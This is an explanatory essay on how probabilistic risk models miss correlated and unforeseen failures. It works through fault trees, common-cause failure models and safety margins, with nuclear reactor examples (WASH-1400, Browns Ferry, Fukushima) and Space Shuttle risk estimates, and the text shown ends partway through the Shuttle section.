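# Risk models that leave out correlated and unforeseen failures, and how to design for what they omit

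## What a risk model counts and what it leaves out

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how likely a complex system is to fail badly. Analysts list the accident sequences they can think of, give each one a probability and add the probabilities up. The best-known early example is the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which covered American nuclear power plants. The method has since spread to spacecraft, power grids and other systems that fail too rarely for analysts to estimate the risk by counting failures. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced PRA to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? They defined risk as the full list of answers, with one line per scenario.

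The total therefore depends on what is on the list and how the analyst combines the entries. If one cause can disable several safeguards at once, or if the system can fail in a way nobody listed, the total will usually be too low. This error becomes more dangerous when people choose designs for their scores, because a design can score well if its weaknesses are ones the model omits.

### A small fault tree

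A PRA usually combines two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as the loss of outside power, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with one undesired event and traces back to the combinations of faults that would produce it. Its result gives the probability for a branch of the event tree.

*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) describes the parts of a fault tree. The undesired event is at the top, and basic events, the faults that the analyst does not break down any further, are at the bottom. Gates connect them. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. In one of the handbook's examples, a plant's onsite supply of direct current fails only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail, which is represented by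 an AND gate with three inputs. Adding an OR gate above it, so that the equipment also loses power if the switchboard fails, completes a small tree.

Now some invented numbers. Each generator fails on 0.6% of the occasions when the plant needs it, the battery on 1%, and the switchboard on one in a million. At the AND gate the analyst multiplies: 0.006 × 0.006 × 0.01 is 3.6 in 10 million. At the OR gate the analyst adds, which gives about 1.4 in a million. (Strictly one should subtract the chance that both inputs occur together, but with numbers this small it makes no difference.)

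Three fairly mediocre machines therefore make up a supply that fails about once in three million demands. This figure comes from multiplying their failure probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that one component's failure leaves the others' failure probabilities unchanged. Otherwise, the chance that A and B both fail is the chance that A fails times the chance that B fails *given that A has failed*. Vesely and colleagues tell analysts to write any such dependence into the gate's inputs, but an analyst may miss some, and the finished diagram will look just as tidy without them.

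### Three errors

The simplest error is a wrong parameter. The analyst put the generator's probability of failure at 0.6%, but it is really 2%. The extreme case is an underappreciated risk, a failure that the model includes but gives far too low a probability. Better data corrects this kind of error, at least in principle.

Missing dependence between listed events is harder to spot, because every component can be on the list with the right probability and the product of those probabilities can still be badly wrong. *Dependent Failures*, a set of lecture slides by Zio, gives an example. Each unit in a system is out of action 20% of the time, and the designer wants the whole system to be unavailable with a probability of about one in 10 billion. If the units fail independently, 14 in parallel are enough, since 0.2 multiplied by itself 14 times is 1.6 in 10 billion. But all 14 draw on one power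 supply, which fails with a probability of one in 100,000. The system cannot be more reliable than its power supply, so the calculation is too optimistic by a factor of about 60,000, and adding a fifteenth unit would not help. This is a common-cause failure, in which two or more components fail from one shared cause.

Then there are events missing from the list altogether, or unmodelled failures. Vesely and colleagues are frank that the faults in a tree are not exhaustive and cover only those the analyst finds most credible. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual on the subject, divide the omissions into known and unknown. A plant may have no earthquake analysis, or none for accidents during shutdown, and everyone knows it; the analyst can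 then extend the model or work out an upper bound for the missing piece. For unknown omissions no such calculation is available, and the manual falls back on other methods such as safety margins, meaning capacity held beyond what the model shows to be necessary. (The manual has its own three-way split, into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. The treatment of common causes comes under "model".)

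Critics of the Reactor Safety Study emphasized this last error. They argued that the list of possible accidents is infinite while the analysis is finite, and they worried about the accidents the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point but replied that every alternative to building reactors also has unlisted failures, so incompleteness alone cannot settle the choice. They were right, though the gaps may be larger for some options than for others. They also proposed adding a final category, "other", to the list and estimating its frequency with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on evidence. There is always some evidence for this estimate, because any accident that had already happened would be listed by name, so none in the "other" category has happened yet.

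A record with no unlisted accidents puts an upper bound on their rate, but the bound is rarely low enough to be reassuring. A thousand reactor-years without an unlisted accident are still compatible with one every 300 reactor-years or so. An analyst who claims a risk of one in a million must get most of the confidence for that claim from something other than the record. A model's completeness is the share of the true total risk that comes from the failures it includes, and a "completeness factor" is an attempt to correct the model's total for the failures it omits.

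### When two units share their bad days

Zio's power supply is an easy dependence to include, since the analyst can add it to the model as one more basic event. Often there is no shared part to add. Two generators may stand in separate buildings with separate fuel tanks and still both be more likely to fail in extreme cold or after a season of careless maintenance. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, traces the mathematics of this to two models from the 1980s, one by Hughes for hardware and one by Eckhardt and Lee for software, which seem to have been developed independently.

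Let θ be the probability that a generator fails under the conditions of a particular day. Some days are harder than others, so θ varies. Suppose also that on any given day the two generators fail independently, so that neither has any influence on the other. The chance that both fail on that day is then θ × θ, or θ². To get the long-run chance of a double failure, average this over all days, which gives E[θ²], where E stands for the average. The analyst who assumes independence does these steps in the other order: first average θ, then square the average, which gives E[θ]². The difference between the two is the definition of the variance, so

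E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The independence model leaves out the last term, the variance. This variance is positive unless the chance of failure is the same every day, so the model otherwise underestimates how often two backups of the same type will fail together.

Squaring the average failure probability can greatly underestimate the chance of a double failure. Suppose θ is 0.001 on 99% of days and 0.5 on the remaining 1%. The average is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.006, the figure in the fault tree above. Squaring it gives a double-failure probability of about 3.6 in 100,000. The true probability is 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5², or about 2.5 in 1,000, which is about 70 times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% of days when θ is 0.5.

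Littlewood explains the result by treating the first unit's failure as evidence about the conditions. In this example, five-sixths of all single failures happen on bad days, so once the first generator has failed, today is probably a bad day, and the chance that the second fails too is about 42%. Under the independence model, it would be 0.6%. Using the corrected figure in the fault tree raises the chance of losing power from 1.4 to about 26 in a million, even assuming that the battery works equally well in all weathers.

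The variance term also changes how much redundancy helps. If failures were independent, adding a third generator would make it about 170 times less likely that all the generators fail. In fact it only halves that risk, because on a bad day the third generator has a 50% chance of not starting.

One might hope that a long enough service record would expose all this. It won't, if the record consists of single failures. Test one generator at a time on randomly chosen days, and the share of failures converges on the average of θ. It contains no information about how θ is spread around that average. Here are three worlds with the same record:

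| How conditions vary | One generator fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Every day is the same | 0.6% | 3.6 in 100,000 |
| 1% of days are bad (θ = 0.5), the rest good (θ = 0.001) | 0.6% | 2.5 in 1,000 |
| On 0.6% of days failure is certain, otherwise impossible | 0.6% | 6 in 1,000 |

In the third world the second generator is useless. A million more tests of one generator at a time would give the middle column to several decimal places but would not change the right-hand column. Telling these worlds apart requires observing both generators on the same day or recording the conditions along with each failure. Double failures are rare, so such data take a long time to collect.

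When the analyst knows the conditions, the remedy is to compute the failure probability of the whole system under each condition before averaging over them. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for teams of language models, using classes of demand as the conditions and including terms for common causes within each class. When the conditions are unknown, nuclear analysts often assume that a fixed fraction of failures, called the beta factor, disables all the units together.

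The direction of the error depends on the layout. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that when failures are positively correlated, assuming independence underestimates the chance that both of two backups fail and overestimates the chance that at least one of two parts fails. For the generators above, independence gives a 1.19% chance of at least one failure, while the true figure is 0.95%, because the failures bunch together on fewer days. A system that needs every part to work is therefore slightly more reliable than its model predicts. The error also depends on whether the two units are of the same type. If they are of different types, the covariance of their failure probabilities replaces the variance, and covariance can be negative. Littlewood shows that if one type struggles in the cold and the other in the heat, the pair can fail together less often than independence predicts.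 This is the theoretical case for diversity, the use of safeguards that differ in design, supplier or principle.

The same algebra applies to an analyst's uncertainty about θ. Suppose all days are alike, but the analyst has one set of data for both generators and cannot tell whether θ is 0.001 or 0.011. If the two values are equally likely, the average is again 0.006, but the expected chance of a double failure is 6.1 in 100,000 rather than 3.6, because an estimate that is too low for one generator is too low for both. Drouin and colleagues call this the state-of-knowledge correlation, and it does shrink as single-failure data accumulate. They warn against confusing it with common-cause failure and want a PRA to include both.

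### The chance that the argument is wrong

A correction for dependence still relies on somebody having thought of the dependence. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the possibility that the analysis contains a mistake its authors know nothing about. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

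A safety report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is right. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the total risk. This is a thousand times the reported figure, which hardly affects the total.

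One in 1,000 may not be too pessimistic, even for careful scientists. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that papers in the top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physics may well do better, but physicists make serious errors too. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

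The main test case in the paper is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. An older machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island, had raised a similar fear about "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists had put that risk below two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, over a million times the risk they had calculated. The argument did contain a flaw. It relied on the Earth and the stars having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it.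 They repaired the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The older collider had by then been running for five years with the flawed argument as its safety case.

The physicists Giddings and Mangano concluded that black holes from the LHC posed no significant risk, but they published no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. A figure that small makes the first term of the formula negligible, so Ord and colleagues ask how small the second term would have to be. The loss of the Earth would mean at least 6.5 billion deaths. If society would accept an expected toll of 1,000 from the experiment, the second term must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, which they consider a generous assumption,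 then P(X|not A), the probability of disaster given such a flaw, must be below 0.15%. They stress that the numbers are illustrative. But nobody had offered any argument for a value that low, and they concluded that the safety report should not be the last word. The collider has since run without harm, which would be expected whether the risk was 10⁻⁴⁰ or one in 10 million.

When a risk estimate is as low as one in a billion, doubt about the argument behind it is mainly a reason to suspect a higher risk, because the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. For ordinary risks, the true risk might just as well be lower than the estimate.

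The main difficulty is estimating P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. The model is no guide in that case, so somebody has to judge the probability without one. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give it for the LHC, and the result depends heavily on the guess. If the argument has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, a guess of one in ten makes the catastrophe a one-in-10,000 risk, and a guess of one in a million brings it back to one in a billion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to such complaints that imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement are common and unavoidable in risk management, and that declining to choose is itself a choice. That seems right, but it doesn't make the guess more reliable.

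Some reasoning can narrow it. Most flaws are harmless, since a mistake in a proof that the Earth is safe does not put the Earth in danger. A disaster also needs some plausible route from the flaw to the harm, which is why the formula is no reason to avoid dropping a pencil. And several arguments can support the same conclusion. Giddings and Mangano argued that small black holes would evaporate; that if they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, in which case natural collisions would already have revealed the danger; and that if they lost their charge, any kind able to eat the Earth quickly would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster requires all three arguments to fail. They give less protection if they are likely to fail together, and arguments from the same physics can share a mistake, just as cold weather can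 stop two generators on the same night.

Unlike the physicists, engineers can reduce P(X|not A) itself, by building a system with enough margin, or enough safe ways to fail, that a mistake in the analysis does not lead to a catastrophe.

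## Nuclear reactors: adding shared causes to the model

Reactor safety relies heavily on redundancy, so reactor engineers encountered shared causes of failure early. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission was planning a large study of accident risk, although earlier estimates of accident probabilities had differed wildly. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, a commission official, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The commission went ahead, and Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed some 60 people over three years at a cost of about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known by its document number, WASH-1400.

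Plants of the type that Rasmussen's team studied had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without melting any fuel. That record is compatible with about one melt every 70 reactor-years. Using event trees and fault trees, the team estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. They said their accident probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction.

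The team knew that failures could be dependent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, published in 2018, quotes their list of possible shared causes: a common property, process, environment or external event. Where the team suspected a dependence that they could not analyse, they estimated the probability of joint failure as the geometric mean of two extremes. One extreme was the product of the individual failure probabilities, which assumes independence. The other was the smallest single probability, which assumes that whenever the most reliable component fails, the others fail too. For three pumps that each fail on one demand in 100, the extremes are one in a million and one in 100, so the estimate is one in 10,000, with no evidence from the pumps themselves to support it.

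### Browns Ferry and the Lewis review

On 22 March 1975, seven months before the final report, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama provided a real example of a shared cause. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks around some cables set fire to the foam that sealed the gap. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling systems, because the cables of systems that looked separate on a diagram ran close together through the building. The operators kept the core under water with pumps meant for other jobs.

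In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the fault-tree method sound and wanted the commission to use it more. But they judged the error bounds in the study "greatly understated", in part because nobody could quantify common-cause failures. They also doubted the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added almost nothing to the risk.

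The Lewis committee would not say whether the study's core-melt figure was too high or too low. The Browns Ferry fire gave reasons to suspect either. A single candle had disabled many safeguards, which suggested that the study was too optimistic about dependence. But the operators had improvised a way out of the accident, and the study gave no credit for that kind of adaptability. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compared the Lewis report with reviews for the electricity industry's research institute, did, however, give figures. It estimated that the study's mean was too high by a factor of 12 and its error bars too narrow by a factor of 13, and it ruled out the mean being too low by a factor of 4 or more.

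### The beta factor

Karl Fleming, an engineer at the company General Atomic, proposed a simpler treatment in the mid-1970s: the beta factor mentioned earlier, a fixed fraction β of failures that disable the whole group. If Q is the probability that a pump fails on demand, the model splits it into (1 − β)Q for failures that are the pump's own and βQ for failures from shared causes. A group of n pumps then fails if the shared cause strikes or if all n pumps happen to fail separately:

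P(all n fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ.

Suppose each pump fails on one demand in 100 and β is 5%. The probability of a shared failure is then 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, and each pump's probability of failing independently is 0.0095. The probability that all three pumps fail is 0.0005 + 0.0095³, or about 0.000501, which is about one in 2,000. Assuming independence gives one in a million, so leaving out the 5% of failures that are shared makes the estimate too low by a factor of 500. In terms of the earlier variance identity, the model represents one demand in 2,000 as a bad day on which every pump is certain to fail.

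| Arrangement | If all failures are independent | With β = 5% within each type |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical pumps | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Three identical pumps | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| Four identical pumps | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| Two pairs of different types | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2.9 million |

Adding a fourth identical pump cuts the risk by less than 0.2%. The fourth pump cuts it far more if the plant uses two pumps of one type and two of another. Each pair fails on about one demand in 1,700, and multiplying the two probabilities gives a one in 2.9 million chance that both pairs fail.

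That last multiplication assumes that the two types share no cause of failure, so it repeats the independence assumption at a higher level. Suppose that one pump failure in 1,000 comes from something that disables both types, such as debris blocking a common water intake. This adds one in 100,000 to the probability of losing all four pumps and makes the total about 30 times higher. In his lecture slides *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand distinguishes the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several did. His coupling factors are all similarities: the same design, hardware, software, installers, maintenance staff, procedures or location. Buying from a second manufacturer removes the shared design, hardware and software but leaves the other similarities in place.

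### Alpha factors

Shared causes often disable two pumps out of three, which the beta factor cannot represent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the alpha-factor model in its own plant models, and it can represent these partial failures. Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, define α₁ as the fraction of failure events in which exactly one component fails, α₂ as the fraction in which exactly two fail, and so on up to the size of the group.

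Imagine a record of 100 failure events in groups of three pumps: 95 involved one pump, three involved two and two involved all three. The alpha factors are then 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. Counted by pump, these events contain 95 + 6 + 6 = 107 failures, of which six belong to triple events. So when a pump fails, the chance that it is part of a triple failure is 6/107, or 5.6%. Multiplying by Q = 0.01 gives a triple failure on about 5.6 demands in 10,000. The general formula, for plants that test all the pumps together, does the same thing:

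Q_k = [k / C(m − 1, k − 1)] × (α_k / α_t) × Q, where α_t = α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mα_m.

Here Q_k is the probability that a shared cause disables a particular set of k of the m pumps, and C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of such sets that include any given pump. For a double failure in the example, k is 2 and each pump belongs to two pairs, so each pair fails together on about 2.8 demands in 10,000.

In the same record, 12 of the 107 pump failures were shared, which gives a beta factor of 11%. With that factor, the estimated chance of losing all three pumps is about one in 900, roughly twice the alpha-factor result, because the beta-factor model counts every double failure as a triple one. If the plant needs two of the three pumps, the beta factor instead underestimates the chance of having too few, at 0.14% against 0.16% with alpha factors.

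Real alpha factors come from a database of failures at American plants that Idaho National Laboratory keeps for the commission. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate α₂ at 1.07% for motor-driven pumps in a group of two failing to start. That corresponds to about 2% of each pump's failures, so the 5% in the example above is somewhat pessimistic for an average pair. The figure varies with the cause of failure and rises to 3.5% for environmental causes such as heat or debris.

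The laboratory recorded 32.8 common-cause events a year between 1997 and 2001 but only 3.3 a year between 2017 and 2020. Events that disabled a whole group fell from five a year to one every two years. The decline is good for the plants, but with less data the estimates depend increasingly on prior assumptions, and Ma and Zhang's team think the method may have to change.

Alpha factors also affect how likely the other pumps are to have failed when one is found broken. In the three-pump example with a beta factor of 5%, finding one pump broken raises the chance that the other two have also failed from one in 2,000 to about one in 20. Under independence, it would be one in 10,000. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses such calculations to grade the seriousness of lapses by plant owners, who often contest them by testing the remaining pumps successfully or pointing to parts that differ between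 the pumps. The commission does not accept a successful test as proof that there was no potential for a common failure, since a lapse such as poor maintenance could have affected the other pumps too. *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) describes commercial software for monitoring a plant's current risk that drops the common cause once the other pumps have passed a test. The two practices are compatible because a plant operator deciding what to do today needs to know whether the other pumps work, whereas the regulator is judging how easily the lapse could have disabled them all.

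### When the dependence is poorly known

An analyst with no data on dependence can refuse to assume anything about it. If A and B are two failures, the probability that both happen must lie between two limits, known as the Fréchet bounds:

max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

For two of the pumps, the bounds are zero and one in 100. They are certainly correct, but so wide that the second pump might add no protection. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues, 2022) narrows them by letting the analyst enter a range for the correlation between the two failures and obtain a range for the joint probability. The joint probability is very sensitive to this correlation. A correlation of 0.05, which researchers in many fields would dismiss as negligible, makes a double pump failure six times as likely as it would be if the failures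 were independent.

Miralles-Dolz and colleagues tried the method on a standard fault tree for a pressure tank. If failures are independent, the tank system's probability of failure is 3 to 4 in 100,000. With no assumption about dependence, the range is 2.5 to 19 in 100,000. This range is fairly narrow because the tree has only one AND gate, and most of the risk under independence comes from single components. The bounds are widest for the systems that rely most on redundancy. For three redundant pumps, the same method gives an upper bound 10,000 times the figure for independent failures.

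With a little data, the analyst can use Bayes' theorem, but the starting belief may then dominate the answer. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, take four redundant components and 36 failure events: 35 single failures, one double, and none in which three or four components failed. The updated estimate of α₄, the share of events that disable all four, is

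(n₄ + s t₄) / (N + s),

where n₄ is the number of quadruple failures seen (zero), N is the total number of events (36), t₄ is the prior guess at α₄, and s is the number of observations that the guess is worth. A prior guess of 0.5% worth ten observations gives 0.1%. A prior that spreads belief evenly over the four outcomes, worth four observations, gives 2.5%. The data are the same, and the estimates differ by a factor of about 25.

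Their remedy is to update a set of priors and report the range of results. The analyst chooses the upper limit on s by asking how many single failures it would take to halve the upper estimate for multiple failures. They suggest ten, with a lower limit of one, and keep the prior guess of 0.5%. The range for α₄ is then 0.014% to 0.109%. This range shows the analyst's doubt better than a single figure would, but it does not contain the 2.5% from the evenly spread prior, because a robust analysis covers only the priors that the analyst chose to include.

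More data make the choice matter less. In another example, with invented but realistic numbers, two power lines have 11 failure events in 12 years, and three of those events cut both lines. The method estimates 0.19 to 0.24 double failures a year. Such data are rare for reactors, because a plant that lost all its backups every few years would be shut down.

### The prediction and the record

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared the Reactor Safety Study with what happened afterwards. By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. That is about one in 5,000 reactor-years, four times the study's figure. Other ways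 of counting give quite different ratios:

| What to count | Observed rate per reactor-year | Compared with 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three accidents to 2012 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times |
| Five melted reactors to 2012 | 1 in 3,000 | 6.6 times |
| Two accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years | 1 in 2,000 | 10 times |
| Only Fukushima, as the one known type of risk | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 times |

Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima once because it had one initiating event, but three reactors melted there. The study's figure was for a single reactor, so counting all five melted reactors is the fairer test of its average. However, that count overstates the strength of the statistical evidence, because the three Fukushima reactors did not melt independently.

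The tenfold figure comes from stopping the count soon after Chernobyl. A period that ends just after an accident tends to overstate the rate, so it is better to treat the figure as a high estimate than as the risk in 1975. The count also leaves out smaller meltdowns at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Including them would double the number of accidents, although none of the three reactors was of a type Rasmussen's team had studied.

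Neither was Chernobyl, and the study's estimate applied only to American plants. These had run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years by 2012, with one core melt. At the estimated rate of one per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one by then was about 18%, so the American record alone is weak evidence against the study. The worldwide record is harder to reconcile with the estimate, because three or more accidents had only a 4% chance if the figure was right everywhere. Reactors worldwide have since run for more than 5,000 reactor-years without another core melt, which lowers the observed rate to about one per 7,000 reactor-years.

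The last row of the table concerns completeness. Benjamin and colleagues attribute Three Mile Island mainly to inadequate control-room instruments, and Chernobyl to operators' actions that no risk analysis of the time covered. Without those two accidents, the study looks accurate, because it estimated the failures it listed fairly well. But unlisted failures caused two of the three accidents, so its completeness on this very small sample was about one-third.

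### One flood at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid. The emergency diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high swept over the site, where Units 1 to 4 stood 10 metres above the sea. It flooded the basements that held most of the generators, switchgear and batteries. Only one of the plant's 13 generators kept supplying power. Without power from the others, the operators could not keep Units 1, 2 and 3 cool, and their cores melted.

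The plant had some diversity as well as redundancy. Most of its generators needed seawater for cooling, but a few used air. Two of the air-cooled generators serving the damaged units still worked after the flood, but the switchgear that connected them to the plant was under water. The only generator that kept running was an air-cooled one at Unit 6, where the ground was three metres higher, and the operators used it to save Units 5 and 6.

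An analyst who used the study's figure for each reactor and assumed that the reactors were independent would calculate a one in 8 trillion chance of three particular reactors melting down in the same year. A beta factor for diesel generators would not have corrected this. Nuclear analysts use "common-cause failure" mainly for similar components that fail together for reasons the model does not spell out, such as poor maintenance. They treat floods, fires and earthquakes as initiating events, each with its own analysis. If they underestimate the probability of a flood, even accurate alpha factors will not correct the error. The owner of the Fukushima plant, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had calculated in 2008 that waves of up to 15.7 metres were possible, but it had not raised the defences. Benjamin and colleagues classify Fukushima as a known risk, while conceding that others would call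 it underappreciated, a description that the 2008 calculation supports.

Failures across several units remain a weak point. The American database records common-cause events one reactor at a time, so its alpha factors reveal little about causes that affect neighboring reactors. Some plant models apply them across units anyway. Ma and colleagues reported in 2026 that the commission worries this overstates the risk, since equipment at different units usually has less in common. The laboratory plans to test this by studying diesel generators, cooling-water pumps and strainers. The concern is reasonable for ordinary maintenance errors, but a large flood can affect several units at once because they share a site.

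### Engineering replies

Engineers have also tried to make shared causes less harmful, whatever their probability. After the Browns Ferry fire, they turned to physical separation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1980 fire rule requires plants to protect at least one set of the equipment needed for a safe shutdown from any single fire. For example, owners can put a three-hour fire barrier between redundant cables, or keep the cables 20 feet apart with nothing combustible in between and install fire detectors and automatic suppression. Designers can follow the rule without foreseeing what might start a fire, such as the candle at Browns Ferry.

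Defence in depth is a broader approach that provides successive layers of protection, so that safety does not rest on any one of them. At Three Mile Island about half the core melted, but the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactivity. But a single cause can make several layers fail. At Fukushima the loss of power stopped the cooling and also made it much harder to vent the containments, which then leaked.

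After Fukushima, the commission ordered American plants to keep portable pumps, generators and other equipment in protected storage, ready to restore cooling after an event worse than the plant was designed for. The 2012 order became a permanent rule in 2019. The industry keeps more sets of equipment at two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix. A portable pump can replace an installed one whether it was disabled by a flood, a fire or something nobody anticipated. But moving and connecting the pump requires a passable road, a working connection point and available staff, so a large enough disaster could make this backup unusable too.

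If every redundant channel of a digital control system runs the same program, a single fault in that program can disable them all when they receive the same input. Since 1993 the commission has expected applicants to show that a plant could cope with such a fault, usually by means of a different backup system. In 2023 it began to accept risk calculations as part of the case for other solutions, but the data for those calculations are still sparse. Ma and colleagues distinguish faults that disable redundant channels of one control system from failures of a control system that spread to the equipment it runs. They would model the second kind explicitly, as ordinary dependences in the fault tree. In July 2026 the laboratory was still examining whether operating experience could support estimates of digital common-cause failure. An executive order of May 2025 had directed the commission to revise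 its regulations wholesale within 18 months, which meant that the rules on both portable equipment and digital controls could change.

### Can the model absorb the problem?

Bäckström and colleagues, who work for a company that sells risk-assessment software, describe common-cause modelling as a standard and easy-to-use tool. That description is reasonable for similar components with a failure record, because a few parameters are enough to make the large correction from one in a million to one in 2,000. But the usual models assume that all the components in a group are alike, so they fit poorly when plants deliberately mix types. Bäckström and colleagues offer a more flexible version that is slightly less precise.

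The tool's results also depend on which components and causes analysts list. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that plant risk studies assumed no damage from ageing, treated reactor vessels as unable to fail and expected workers to make fewer mistakes than experience showed. Analysts could include all of these in a model, and have since added a good deal on human error, so the objections apply more to particular studies than to the method.

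Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2022), in *A Note on Probability Quantification for Protective System Efficacy Analysis*, argue that the obstacle is one of principle. A protective system matters when an event requires it to work. If that event is also the first sign of an undiscovered failure mode, what engineers knew beforehand doesn't define when it will occur. They therefore can't use that knowledge to calculate the probability that the protection will fail at that moment. Analysts who calculate a probability anyway are assuming, usually without saying so, that they have already discovered every failure that matters.

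By this argument, we cannot derive the risk of unlisted failures from the model itself. We could still estimate it roughly from outside, using a category for "other" accidents like Kaplan and Garrick's, or by comparing predictions with the record. The reactor record suggests multiplying the 1975 figure by roughly four. That increase could change a decision about whether to build a plant. It would not help a designer decide which wall to raise or which cables to move, or choose between two plants, since both risks would be multiplied by the same number.

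Wortman and colleagues therefore want regulators to keep requiring margin and defence in depth whatever the calculated risk, and their example supports them. In December 1995 a reactor at the South Texas Project shut down after an electrical fault, and three of its 57 control rods stopped a few inches short of full insertion. All the rods had passed their test after the last refuelling. Investigators found that radiation had made fuel assemblies of a new design prone to buckling, which nobody had foreseen. The reactor still shut down safely because its designers had provided more control-rod capacity than it needed.

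## The Space Shuttle: a margin for risks nobody had modelled

The spare control-rod capacity at South Texas was a physical margin. Engineers can also keep a margin in the probability, by requiring a design's calculated risk to be lower than the risk they would accept, which leaves room for whatever the analysts missed. The Space Shuttle offers unusually good evidence on how big that margin should be, because NASA flew it 135 times between 1981 and 2011, losing two crews, and analysts estimated the risk repeatedly during those years.

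Benjamin and colleagues collected the main estimates:

| Date | Chance of losing the crew on one flight | How the analysts got it |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement, by the firm J. H. Wiggins |
| 1983 | About 1 in 35 | A similar approach with more use of failure data, by R. K. Weatherwax |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | NASA's first in-house PRA, covering ascent, re-entry and landing, but only the propulsion and three systems of the orbiter |
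| 1998 | 1 in 234 | A similar, unpublished analysis that did not integrate the parts |
| 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full PRAs, after the second accident |

Opinions inside NASA varied even more. In *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, Pearlman (2011) quotes a newspaper report that in the early years managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000 and engineers put it at about 1 in 100. John Shannon, who ran the programme at the end, told the newspaper that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. Nobody could have worked out the exact figure, but by 1983 Weatherwax had used records of past failures to estimate a risk nearly 3,000 times the managers' number.

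### Running the model backwards

In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, NASA engineer Hamlin (2011) estimated in hindsight how risky the Shuttle's early flights had been. Hamlin took the full PRA as it stood after 30 years of flying, including the lessons of the two accidents, and changed it to match the Shuttle's design and operation at selected earlier flights. The estimated risk was about 1 in 12 for the first flight and about 1 in 10 for each of the flights leading up to the first accident.

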